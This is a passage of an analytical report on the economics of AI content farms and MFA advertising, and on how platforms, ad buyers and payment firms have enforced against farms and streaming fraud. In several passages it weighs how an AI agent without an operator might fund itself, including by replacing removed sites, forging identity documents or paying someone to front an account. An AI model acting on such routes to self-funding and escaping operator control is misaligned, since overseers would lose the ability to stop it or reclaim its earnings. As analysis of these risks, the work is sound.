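The ANA's median price for ads on the open market in early 2026 was $3.58 per thousand. If an MFA site sells its ads for 25% less and keeps 70.5% of the money, it receives about $1.89 per thousand, or 0.19 cents per ad. If it pays 5 cents for each visitor, a made-up price, it has to show each one 27 ads to cover the cost. A page with ten slots that each show four ads in turn earns 7.6 cents per visit, a profit of 2.6 cents.

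At that rate, 100,000 visits would cost $5,000 and make a profit of about $2,600. But if ad prices fell by slightly more than a third, the site would lose money on every visitor. The owner also has to pay for the visits before the ad money arrives. An AI agent that started with $100 could buy 2,000 visits and make a profit of about $51, but it would probably have to wait weeks for the ad money before buying more.

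*Fraud Alert! AI Slop "Dream Girls" Are an Advertiser's Nightmare* (Saporta and Gantman, 2026) describes networks that DoubleVerify found advertising AI girlfriends. In their mobile ads, AI-generated women invite users to design a companion. Clicking instead opens an AI-written page of links, which lead to a page of fake search results with ads and links to more slop sites. DoubleVerify traced more than a dozen sites with identical layouts, which together had over two million visits a month.

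DoubleVerify's revenue estimate for one such network implies very small margins. If the network earned $300,000 from 24 million visits a year, each visit brought in 1.25 cents. One person may count as a visit on several of its sites, so the network might be able to pay a few cents for a click and still make a profit. That would explain the provocative ads, since an ad that more people click usually costs less per click.

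It is less clear who was paying. DoubleVerify says the ads were from legitimate advertisers. But Rocky Moss, DeepSee's chief executive, told Digiday that he hadn't seen brand ads on the pages he tracked, and that the money probably came mainly from people buying ads through Google's ad service. The operators used AI to make both the ads and the pages, but DoubleVerify doesn't report any sign that an agent ran the business.

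### The fall in spending after 2023

The ANA's 2023 study analysed $123 million that 21 advertisers had spent between September 2022 and January 2023. MFA sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the ads. The ANA applied the 15% to the whole open-web market, worth $88 billion a year, and estimated that MFA sites receive $13 billion a year. That estimate assumes the 21 large advertisers were typical of the whole market.

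Exchanges and agencies soon announced they were blocking MFA sites. In September 2023 the ANA and three other trade groups agreed on how to define them. Jounce Media found that MFA sites' share of the ad space on offer halved between June 2023 and March 2024, according to MediaPost. But in January 2024 Adalytics found ads on MFA sites from 16 of the 17 study participants whose names were public, and from all seven big agency groups.

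The spending figures fell further. The ANA published the first results of its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* in June 2024 and an update that December.

| Period | Average MFA share of spending | Median advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | 10% |
| January to May 2024 | 4% | 0.6% |
| April to September 2024 | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| July to September 2025, web and mobile only | 0.7% | 0.5% |

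The last average isn't comparable with the others because by then the ANA counted only the MFA spending left after subtracting fees, bot traffic and ads that nobody could see. The ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2024), the December update, describes this method in its notes. The medians are a better guide because they are shares of all spending, even in the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025). The median fell from 10% to 0.5%, so the typical advertiser in the ANA's group had cut its MFA spending by about 95%.

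### The rise in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, the share of ad spending that went to made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, counted after other losses, rose to 1.1% from 0.4% the quarter before. AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* (2026) calls this the first rise since 2023. The ANA's figures show an earlier rise, from 4% to 6.2% during 2024, but the two measurement periods overlap, and one careless advertiser can move the average of such a small group.

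The 2026 rise may also come from a change in which advertisers supplied data, as their number went from 35 to 66 that quarter. If the original 35 stayed at 0.4% and every advertiser counted equally, the 31 newcomers would have needed to average only 1.9% to produce the whole increase. That would be an ordinary figure for companies that hadn't yet cleaned up their buying. The ANA mentions AI slop as a growing kind of MFA site, but its figures don't show that slop caused the rise.

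The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026), an advertising industry group, worked with the ANA and the data firm Fiducia on a separate study that measured slop directly. They counted mass-produced AI content as slop only if it had little or no human input, originality or value to an audience. This excludes automated sports scores, for instance, and articles that a person has edited and added to.

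The study used two methods on the same advertising data. DeepSee classified whole websites, covering $34 million of spending, and found that 2.4% went to slop. Mobian, another classification firm, examined individual pages, and people checked the ones it flagged. Its analysis covered $15 million of spending and found that 1.3% went to slop. The slop sites published articles on parenting, travel, recipes, hairstyles and personal finance, topics much like those Demand Media's freelancers had written about.

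Slop scored better on ad quality than other ad space. Only 0.05% of its traffic was invalid, against 0.32% for clean sites, and 77.2% of its ads were viewable, against 74.9%. Advertisers paid $7.08 per thousand slop ads that passed the quality tests, and $6.15 per thousand on clean sites. TAG concludes that slop's good scores raised its price. That is plausible, but the price per thousand passing ads also rises when fewer ads pass, so the higher figure doesn't prove that buyers bid more for slop.

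TAG also reports that 88% of the slop was on MFA sites. If this is a share of spending, MFA slop received between 1.1% and 2.1% of open-web ad spending, at least as much as the ANA's 1.1% for all MFA sites in the same quarter. Both figures can be right, because the ANA's figure includes television ads and leaves out spending already lost to other problems. Together they still suggest that AI now writes a large part of what MFA sites publish.

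These shares also give a rough idea of what a slop site earns. If they held across the $88 billion market, advertisers would spend between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion a year on slop sites, and the publishers would keep about 70% of that. DeepSee's list has 221,194 slop domains, according to Digiday, so an equal split would give each domain between $300 and $560 a month before any spending on visitors. That is less than the $30 a day, or about $900 a month, that the OpenLife agent sami had to run on. Real earnings would be very unequal, and advertisers outside the ANA's group may be less careful, so the true average could be quite different.

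### More sites on a smaller share of the money

NewsGuard's count of AI content farms kept rising while advertisers were leaving MFA sites. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported that the first count, in May 2023, found 49 sites in seven languages. In March 2026, the tracker by Sadeghi and colleagues listed 3,006 sites in 16 languages.

Part of the increase may come from better detection. The tracker's criteria require strong evidence that a site publishes without much human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles. In March 2026 NewsGuard announced a system in which an AI detector finds sites and analysts then review them, and the criteria in that announcement don't mention oversight. NewsGuard also sells ratings of news sites and licenses its list of farms to advertisers, so it benefits if advertisers think the problem is growing. DeepSee sells data too,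 and its much longer list covers all kinds of slop, not just sites that look like news.

Neither count is a good measure of income. A site that costs almost nothing to start can stay on a list for months without earning anything, and the number of farms can grow while their combined share of advertising falls.

### Did advertisers lack the means or the motive?

There is good evidence that advertisers lacked information. Of the 67 that volunteered for the 2023 study, 46 had to drop out because of legal and other obstacles to getting records of their own ads. Kroll found that many buyers didn't know what these records were or how to get them. Even a company that cared could misjudge its exposure to MFA sites. The head of media at one Fortune 500 brand thought it had little exposure in late 2023, but Adalytics, which was working for the brand, found that it had spent over $10 million on them.

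But Kroll also heard repeatedly that anyone could get the records by asking. Some advertisers left the buying to agencies because they "don't want the liability" that comes with knowing. One source said they "win" if they do their job, which they described as getting the same audience for less money.

The speed of the fall suggests that advertisers' motives changed more than their ability to avoid MFA sites. They could have excluded many of these sites before the study came out, since DeepSee already had a list of 4,500 in 2023, which the ANA used to find them in its data. After the study gave marketers an embarrassing number and the press repeated it, the median share dropped from 10% to 0.6% within a year. The ANA gives some of the credit to better detection tools and wider use of lists, but verification firms had more reason to build the tools once their customers wanted them.

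Differences between companies support the same conclusion. In early 2024, 73% of the advertisers in the ANA's group spent an average of 0.5% on MFA sites, while the rest averaged 13%, though both groups bought in the same market and had much the same tools available. That January, Adalytics found many of the large buying platforms placing ads on MFA sites but found no ads from The Trade Desk, so at least one large platform could keep its clients off them. In TAG's study, the share going to slop ranged from 0.11% to 13.84% across advertisers.

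By 2023, advertisers mostly had the means to stop paying for content farms, and they used them once the payments became embarrassing. AI slop changes this only partly, because lists of made-for-advertising (MFA) sites already cover 88% of it and miss the other 12%.

This makes ad income less secure for an agent than the number of farms suggests. Much of the money comes from a minority of careless advertisers, who can stop paying within months if somebody shows them where their ads run. Moss told AdExchanger that exchanges typically don't accept a new site until it has existed for some time, and that AI slop sites often last only 30 or 60 days. He worries more about farms buying older publications with good reputations, which an agent would need money to do. He also advises brands buying through Google's exchange to use only sites that have consistently offered ad space for more than a year.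 If most brands followed that advice, an agent with a new site would have to cover its costs for more than a year before earning anything from them.

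## What enforcement did and how farms responded

Advertisers can cut off a content farm's income by refusing to appear on it, and a search engine can do the same by sending readers elsewhere. On February 24, 2011, Google announced a change to its rankings that pushed down sites that offered readers little or copied text from other sites. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). The update, which became known as Panda, left the farms' pages and accounts in place, but fewer people would click on the pages once they ranked lower.

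### Panda and Demand Media

Demand Media seemed to benefit at first. *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that eHow's score from Sistrix, a research firm that rates how visible sites are in search results, rose from 270 to 310. Rivals such as Mahalo lost ground.

In April Google extended the change to English-language searches worldwide. It also began using data on which sites people had chosen to block, and reached smaller sites that it hadn't been able to judge before. Google (2011) said these new signals affected only about 2% of US searches, but this time eHow fell in the search rankings.

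McGee reports an outside estimate of the damage in *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%*. Demand Media sites received about 0.57% of the visits that Google sent to other sites in early January and 0.34% by April 23, a fall of 40%. eHow lost 29% of its Google traffic, the health site LiveStrong 57%, and the question-and-answer site Answerbag 80%.

Demand Media admitted that the change had hurt it but said outside reports had significantly overstated the damage. Those reports had estimated how visible its pages were in search results, not how many people visited them. The company reported a 20% fall in visits from search and a 12% fall in eHow's page views (Mangalindan, 2011, *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*). The two figures are consistent if search had supplied about 60% of eHow's page views. Both are lower than the Hitwise estimate, perhaps because Hitwise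 counted only Google and other search engines hadn't changed their rankings.

Even a moderate loss of visitors could make Demand Media's articles unprofitable. Suppose it paid $15 for an article with an expected lifetime value of $20. If the article lost 29% of its visits, it would earn $14.20, 80 cents less than it cost. An AI-written article that cost $2.25 would still make $11.95 after the same loss, at least until competition from other farms eliminated the profit. A ranking change that made Demand Media rethink its business might therefore not force a farm that uses AI to do the same.

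The company responded by publishing less. Celeste reports in *Google's content pruning* that Richard Rosenblatt, its chief executive, said it would replace material from ordinary users with longer articles by professional writers. It also took down many of eHow's user-written pages and withdrew others for fact-checking. In October it told its freelancers to expect fewer eHow assignments. Some of them told Mangalindan that the number available had dropped from tens of thousands a day to 500, and on some days to 150. Each writer could usually hold ten assignments at a time, so 50 writers could take all 500.

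By November, Demand Media's shares had fallen nearly 69% since the company went public in January. Yet its third-quarter revenue rose to $78 million, from $65 million a year earlier. Revenue is a poor measure of how much Panda hurt the company, because it includes domain registration and because old articles could keep earning after the company stopped ordering new ones. Investors were probably more worried about whether new articles would make money.

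### New names, new formats and closures

Other farms did worse. Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Two Years Later* followed several of them, using visibility figures from the research firm Searchmetrics.

| Farm | Fall in Google visibility after Panda | Two years later | What its owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Content | 76% | Gone under that name | Yahoo renamed it, moved it to a new address and deleted over 75,000 articles |
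| Mahalo | 77% | 92% below its old level | Cut staff, switched to video, then dropped the brand |
| Suite101 | 81% | 96% below | Announced that it would stop publishing articles |
| HubPages | Not given | 62% below | Moved each author's work to a separate sub-domain |
| FindArticles | 77% | Closed | Redirected its address to another site |

HubPages came closest to evading enforcement. Its visibility partly recovered in the summer of 2011, when it began giving authors their own sub-domains, but most of the gain had disappeared by 2013. Mahalo's founder, Jason Calacanis, gave up on living off AdSense and advised treating search traffic as "a gift that can come and go".

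These companies were unusually vulnerable. Associated Content got about 90% of its visitors from search, and Yahoo had only just bought it, so abandoning the site would have been expensive. HubPages had 1.1 million articles under one name. A person running an AI farm today may have 20 obscure sites and can abandon any of them with little loss. Panda drove several famous farms to stop mass-producing articles, but someone who could start again cheaply could still run that kind of business.

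### How often must a platform remove a farm?

A simple model shows why the cost of starting again matters so much. Suppose a site costs *K* dollars to set up and earns *m* dollars a month. At the end of each month, a platform or ad network removes it with probability *h*, the removal rate. The owner always collects the first month's money. The chance of collecting the second month's is 1 − *h*, the chance of collecting the third month's is (1 − *h*)², and so on. These chances add up to 1/*h* paid months on average, so

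expected gain per site = *m*/*h* − *K*

If a site costs $300 to set up and earns $100 a month, it has to last three months to break even. When a platform removes 20% of such sites each month, they last five months on average and earn $500, a profit of $200. At 50%, they last two months and lose $100. The sites lose money on average if the platform removes more than a third of them each month.

If AI cuts the set-up cost to $50, removing farms no longer deters their owners. Even if a platform removes every farm after one month, each owner earns $100 and makes a $50 profit. To deter them, the platform has to withhold the first payment.

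It could do this by paying nothing for a site's first few months. With *w* unpaid months,

expected gain per site = *m*(1 − *h*)^*w*/*h* − *K*

For the $50 site, the results are:

| Unpaid months at the start | Gain if the removal rate is 20% | Gain if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 | $150 |
| 1 | $350 | $50 |
| 2 | $270 | $0 |
| 3 | $206 | −$25 |

Waiting periods do little by themselves. Going three months without payment makes the site lose money if the platform catches half of the farms each month, but only cuts the owner's profit by about half if it catches a fifth. These calculations exclude running costs, such as new articles, which the owner would have to pay during the wait.

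The model also assumes that each site succeeds or fails independently, which is wrong for sites that share one ad account, as those in the egg family do. AI can reduce the cost of a new site, but it has little effect on the cost of a new account in somebody's name.

An AI agent running its own farm could probably keep *K* very low and could start building a replacement within minutes of losing a site. Demand Media took about six months after its April losses to tell its freelancers that work would be scarce. But people owned every farm described in this section, including any that used AI, so the speed of an agent's response is a guess.

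### Counterfeit shops with spare addresses

The best measurements of how quickly people replace lost sites come from the online trade in counterfeit luxury goods, not from content farms. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked this trade for eight months and found 7,484 shops in Google's results for 16 brands and product types. The sellers drew in customers through about 27,000 "doorway" sites, many of them hacked, which ranked well in Google and sent visitors on to the shops.

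Brand owners went to court to seize the shops' web addresses. Wang and colleagues found that they seized 290 shops, or 3.9%, over the eight months. A seized shop had typically been in the search results for around two months. After 187 of these seizures, the sellers pointed their doorways at a new shop. This took them an average of 7 days in cases brought by one firm acting for the brands and 15 days in the other firm's cases. The brands later seized 81 of the replacements.

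A seller can register a new address in minutes for a few dollars, while the legal process of seizing one can take weeks and cost 50 to 100 times as much. Some sellers switched addresses before a seizure forced them to. One fake Chanel shop's doorways were already sending customers to a second address by the time a brand seized the first.

Seizing 3.9% of shops in eight months is a very low removal rate. If the average shop appeared in the results for only two months, the rate would be about 2% a month. In the model, a site facing that rate lasts 50 months on average. The brands would have had to act far more often to make counterfeiting unprofitable, especially since a handbag that cost as little as $20 to make sold for $250.

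Changes in the search results seemed to have more effect. In December 2013, most of one large campaign's pages dropped out of Google's top 100 results, and half of those that remained carried a warning that the site might be hacked. Orders at its shops fell soon afterwards, and the shops later stopped processing orders. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, the warnings had scared off buyers or the sellers had stopped trying. Overall, Google put warnings on only 2.5% of the results that led to counterfeit shops, and only after the doorway had been active for two to five weeks.

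A content farm should find it harder to recover than these shops did. A counterfeiter who lost a shop still had the doorways, so customers kept coming. An egg blog has no separate doorways and relies on its own search ranking. If Google drops it, the owner loses the readers along with the site, and a new blog has to build its ranking from nothing. Being dropped by a search engine is therefore a greater threat to a farm than having a court take away its address.

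### From ranking rules to unpaid months

Google's 2024 rule against scaled content abuse is still the one that most directly concerns farms. It may be one reason Graphite found that AI articles make up a much smaller share of Google's results than of new articles in general. But the rule hasn't stopped people from opening farms, and some farms have turned to other sources of readers, such as the Discover feed.

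YouTube relied on a threshold instead. In January 2018 it replaced a requirement of 10,000 lifetime views with the current minimums for subscribers and hours of viewing. The threshold delays income, like the unpaid months in the model, but the wait depends on how popular the channel is. A farm with a single hit can qualify in weeks, even though a farm with a hundred unpopular channels may never qualify.

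The threshold mostly stops farms with few viewers. The slop channels that Kapwing identified in 2025 averaged more than 200 million views each, so few of them probably had much trouble qualifying. The higher requirements due in February 2027 will lengthen the wait for new channels but will have little effect on channels that large.

YouTube relies on its rules about what it will pay for to police popular channels. In July 2025 it changed the name of its rule on "repetitious" content to "inauthentic" content and clarified that the rule covered mass-produced videos. Davis's sleep channels were still earning well when Roytburg profiled him some months later. The July 2026 wording is more specific about templates, and it should be easier to enforce against slideshows than against six-hour history videos, whose scripts at least differ from one video to the next.

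Suspension from the programme is a heavier penalty than the removal of a video because it can extend to the owner's other accounts and to money earned before the owner was caught. It works only if YouTube can tell which accounts belong to the same owner.

### Six years of paid bots

Music streaming has produced the best-documented case of someone adapting to enforcement. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, began using bots to play his own songs in 2017. That October, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), which draws on court filings, he calculated that the bots could generate 661,440 plays a day and, at half a cent per play, earn $1,207,128 a year.

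A few songs with hundreds of millions of plays would have looked suspicious. In March 2018 a distributor, one of the companies that place independent musicians' songs on streaming services, flagged one of Smith's songs for signs of abuse. In October it told him that several services had complained and that it planned to remove his releases. Smith denied any fraud. That month he wrote in an email that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

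Smith solved this problem with AI-generated songs. The head of an AI music company and a promoter supplied him with thousands a month, and he eventually had hundreds of thousands. Prosecutors say he wanted so many because the platforms would notice heavy play of any single song (The Washington Times, 2026). As many as 10,000 bot accounts played the songs at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). Smith used the AI and the bots as tools, but he planned the scheme, ran the accounts and collected the money himself.

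He received a total of $8,091,843.64. At half a cent per play, that is about 1.6 billion plays. If he had 200,000 songs, each got around 8,000 plays over seven years, or a little over 1,000 a year, which is not unusual for an obscure band. But together, his songs drew 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for all of Taylor Swift's songs.

The services kept paying until prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, more than six years after the first flag. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streams in the United States, did notice irregularities and withheld its share. Smith lost no money from the distributor's warning and learned from it what to change.

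The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) records that Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and was sentenced to 18 months in prison on October 6. Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years. Smith also agreed to give back the $8 million. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes the case as the first US conviction for streaming fraud. Music Business Worldwide describes a similar case in Denmark, where a court sentenced a man to 18 months in 2024 for using bots on 689 tracks, and a higher court raised the sentence to two years in 2025.

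These sentences may not deter others. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the judge in Smith's case that fraudsters perceive little legal risk, and two convictions in two countries won't change that quickly. Someone who expects to be caught after seven years, if ever, may still take the chance. Prison also deters only people, so the threat might stop an operator from telling an agent to commit fraud but wouldn't deter an agent that has no operator. In that case, a court could only try to seize the agent's money or get a company to switch off its server.

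### Deezer's filter

The French streaming service Deezer has tried to make this kind of fraud pointless without waiting for court rulings. It scans new songs for signs of AI generation, labels those made entirely by AI and keeps them out of its recommendations. It also looks for fake plays and leaves them out when it calculates royalties.

Deezer receives roughly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, and on the busiest days of June 2026 they made up more than half of new uploads, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. This was the first time they had passed half, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. The service tagged 13.4 million such songs in 2025. By October 2026 it had tagged more than 42 million since launching its detector, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter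 content*. It therefore found about twice as many in the first nine and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Hardly anyone listens to AI songs on Deezer. They account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and the company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. If the 85% is right, plays of AI songs by real people made up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. Part of the reason is that Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, which leaves them few ways to find an audience.

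The removal model implies that services should refuse to pay for fake plays, because then the owner doesn't receive even the first payment. Deezer doesn't pay for them, yet the uploads kept growing. The uploaders may not have noticed, but more likely they didn't care, because a distributor can send the same song to many services at once, and a song that earns nothing on Deezer may earn something elsewhere. One service's filter therefore protects its own royalties but does little to discourage farms.

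In July 2026 Deezer went further and said it would delete AI songs used for fraud and those nobody had played for six months. It also plans to let listeners exclude AI music from their searches before the end of the year. Deleting unplayed songs does more to save storage than to punish uploaders, since songs without listeners weren't earning money.

Deezer says its filter catches 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Deezer can't count the songs its filter misses, so the figure presumably comes from tests on songs whose origin it already knew. Songs from a new AI model could be harder to catch. Even at 99.9%, about 90 of the 90,000 AI songs made each day would get through.

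Since 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for a recording with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year. This makes Smith's approach harder. He spread his plays over 200,000 songs, so many would have fallen below the threshold and earned nothing, and concentrating the plays on fewer songs would have made each song easier to notice. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, and it announced a new filter to stop recommending such tracks.

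### Few platforms say how they enforce their rules

Few popular social media platforms limit earnings from AI content, despite the attention to AI slop. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published policies of 40 such platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven had explicit rules on AI content, mostly about harmful material or labels. Only six limited how people could earn money from it.

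Three of the six (Medium, Pixiv and Reddit) ban payment for AI-generated content. DeviantArt lets people sell AI art if they label it. SoundCloud pays for AI songs only if people made them with its partner companies' tools. Most of these platforms are communities for writers and artists, where members have a reason to object to competition from machines. The large video platforms, where farms can make far more money, mainly asked creators to label realistic AI content.

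Only two platforms, Medium and SoundCloud, said anything about how they detect violations of their payment rules. Medium uses software and human reviewers, and it is the only one with a form for reporting AI writing that someone charges for. Gao and colleagues found no platform that let users appeal decisions about such violations, and Medium states that removal from its payment programme is final.

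Platforms may do more than they publish, since explaining a detector helps people evade it. Some of these rules, including YouTube's, have also changed since 2025. When platforms don't publish what they do, outsiders can't easily estimate what share of farms they remove. Medium bans payment for AI articles, but it could be catching nine farms in ten or one in a hundred, and the model's predictions are opposite in those two cases.

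Medium seems to rely more on making AI articles unprofitable than on catching every one. It keeps fully AI-generated stories out of its recommendations, so a story that isn't caught breaking the rules may still find few readers. Gao and colleagues see this as a practical response to the difficulty of identifying AI text. The approach also lets Medium respond to weak suspicions by showing a story to fewer people and save the final penalty for clear cases.

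### The cost to honest publishers

Panda hurt sites that few people would call farms. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* mentions smaller sites, some with a lot of ads, whose pages stopped appearing or slipped down the results. Ciao, a consumer review site owned by Microsoft, lost 94% of its search visibility in Britain, according to Celeste. About.com, a reference site that belonged to the New York Times, also lost readers. The Times, which had paid $410 million for the site in 2005, later cut its valuation by $195 million and sold it for $300 million. Hitwise estimated that Google sent 20% more visitors to YouTube, which it owns.

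Some of these sites were partly at fault, and Google never promised anyone a ranking. But a search engine that judges millions of sites by formula will make many mistakes even if its error rate is low. Suppose a platform has 100,000 sites, 5,000 of them farms. A detector that catches 90% of the farms and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites will remove 4,500 farms and 1,900 honest sites, so about three in ten of the owners who lose their income will have done nothing wrong.

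Thresholds also hurt honest people. When YouTube introduced its 2018 requirements, it said that 99% of the affected channels had made less than $100 in the previous year. Each lost little, but many belonged to hobbyists and beginners who hadn't broken any rule. Waiting to qualify is easier for a farm, which can build up dozens of channels at once, than for a beginner, who usually has one.

Weak enforcement also hurts honest musicians. Streaming services share a pool of money among everyone whose music people play, so fake plays reduce what real musicians get. If bots add 2 million plays to 200 million genuine ones, every honest musician's pay falls by about 1%. Together, those musicians lost most of the $8 million that Smith collected. His lawyers argued that nobody suffered meaningful harm because the losses were spread so widely, which was probably close to true for any single musician.

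Wrongful removals also hurt honest publishers more because they can't replace a site as easily as a farm can. For example, a cook might spend $20,000 testing recipes and building a site that earns $1,000 a month. By the formula above, she gets her money back only if the chance of a wrongful removal stays below 5% a month. A farm that copies her recipes for $50 profits at any removal rate, provided the ad network pays it for the first month.

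## Can an agent be paid without a person's account?

A content farm's owner can replace pages, domains and servers cheaply, but the account that receives the money may be much harder to replace. The best evidence for this comes from email spam.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the companies that a spam sale depends on, from the web address to the bank. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and loaded more than 6 million of the pages in automated browsers. By grouping similar pages, they identified 45 businesses, known as affiliate programmes, that sold drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software through 69,000 domains. The programmes ran the shops and took the payments, while spammers brought in the customers, typically for a commission of 30% to 50%.

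A shop's website doesn't show which bank it uses, so the researchers placed orders to find out. They tried to buy 120 items, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and 49 products arrived.

The 76 orders led to just 13 banks. Three of those banks served the businesses behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This figure measures advertising, not sales, and relies on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. The test orders supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

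A few suppliers also dominated other parts of the trade, but sellers could replace those suppliers more easily.

| What the seller needs | Largest supplier's share | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Almost 40% | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | Just over 10% | From about $30 a month |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks of checks, and possibly lost earnings |

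About 900 accredited registrars sold web addresses, and thousands of companies offered hosting. There were thousands of banks too, but few would knowingly handle sales like these. Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find even a middleman who would provide a working account in less than five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers.

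### What happened when brand owners complained

Brand owners soon began to attack this part of the business. A company would buy its own product from a suspicious shop and report the sale to Visa or MasterCard. The card network then traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results using 429 successful orders from 40 programmes over about two years and records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, a seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then checked where the same programme's next order went.

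| Next order after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to a different bank. About the same proportion stopped taking orders with or without a complaint, and among drug sellers the proportion was lower after a complaint (13%, compared with 18% without one).

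Pirated software was different. For 6 of the 16 software accounts with complaints, no further order succeeded after the account disappeared, compared with 8 of the 44 without complaints. These numbers are small, but sellers described the same thing. One large software company had complained about every programme and then about each new account the programmes opened. In November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum member who had announced a week earlier that the trade was coming to an end wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed". That was an exaggeration. Two programmes had kept their banks by dropping the company's products, which left it with no grounds to complain.

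Sellers who found another bank could still lose a lot of money. Banks and payment firms commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. At that rate, a seller taking in $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back at any one time, while a test purchase cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars.

The sellers who survived tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Real customers disliked these checks, and after one programme began demanding photo ID, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

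Others hid what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90% of drug sales carried the correct category code, but by 2012 around 70% had a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin, without success.

In a talk, McCoy (2016) described "rogue payment facilitators", firms that sold card processing to counterfeit shops and promised it would withstand complaints. The brand owners had made card processing harder to get and probably more expensive, but a seller willing to pay one of these firms could still get it.

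### From spam shops to content farms

The spam shops sold counterfeits, so brand owners had a reason and a right to complain. Nobody owns a subject like boiled eggs, so a content farm that writes about it and breaks no law may never attract a complaint, and its owner can keep the same AdSense account for years.

On the other hand, a content farm has fewer alternatives if it does lose its account. A spam shop could take customers' payments through any bank willing to accept the shop as a client, while an AdSense site is paid by Google, which can stop the ads and withhold the earnings.

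Spammers also show how someone can earn money without a merchant account. The affiliate programmes collected the card payments and sent the spammers their commissions through services such as WebMoney, an online payment system. An AI agent could work for a person or company on similar terms, but it would depend on that person or company to pay it, much as agents now depend on their operators.

### What Google, YouTube and Stripe require

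A person can usually open a payment account in an afternoon and then wait for the mail, but an agent without an operator has trouble at nearly every step.

Besides the ID check and mailed code described earlier, AdSense requires bank details and, in some countries, tax information, according to Google's *Steps to getting paid*. Google pays only when the balance reaches a threshold, $100 in its example. At the illustrative $6 per thousand page views, that takes about 16,700 views. The mailed code usually takes three weeks to arrive, and Google stops the ads if the owner enters it incorrectly three times.

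Google's *Verify your identity using online verification* explains the face scan. The payee photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card, then records a video alone, turning their head slowly. Payees can opt out of automatic face matching, but Google's staff then review their documents. Google may repeat the check, for example if it finds a connection to a terminated account. If the payee fails the check, the ads stop and Google holds the earnings.

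YouTube requires creators to have an AdSense account and to live in a country where the Partner Program is available. Google requires tax information from every creator who earns money on YouTube, wherever they live.

An agent could try to sell something directly instead of relying on advertising, but it would still need a way to take card payments. Stripe is a large company that processes them for online businesses. According to Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts*, a US company might have to provide its address and tax number, the name and date of birth of the person opening the account, and the names of the company's owners. Stripe pauses charges or payouts if required information is missing.

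Setting up a company for the agent doesn't solve this. According to Stripe's *Requests for additional business information*, banking guidelines require Stripe to identify the individuals who own a company, often those with 25% or more, and those who control it, such as the chief executive. Companies listed on a stock exchange don't have to name their owners, but a company set up to run an agent's blog is unlikely to be listed.

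An agent could forge documents, since AI can generate a convincing face and no identity check catches every forger. But the agent would have to pass every later check too, and could lose months of earnings by failing one.

An agent could also pay somebody to open an account for it. The account would be in that person's name, and if they kept the money, the agent would have no obvious way to get it back.

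Most agents therefore have to be paid through an operator's account. An agent can still support itself this way, but the operator can keep its earnings and switch it off.

The identity checks therefore limit agents' independence more than their profits. They also make it harder for an agent to copy itself, because giving ten copies an AdSense account each would require ten people willing to show their faces for Google's identity check.

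### Wallets and machine payments

Cryptocurrency seems to offer a way to be paid without a person's account. A person or a program can create a wallet and receive money in it without showing identification. It usually makes sense to hold the money in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar, because other cryptocurrencies can lose much of their value in a month.

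A system called x402 lets programs pay each other this way. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, trace its name to an old web status code, 402 "Payment Required", which was supposed to let browsers pay small sums for pages. This never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. An agent can make such decisions quickly, within limits its operator sets.

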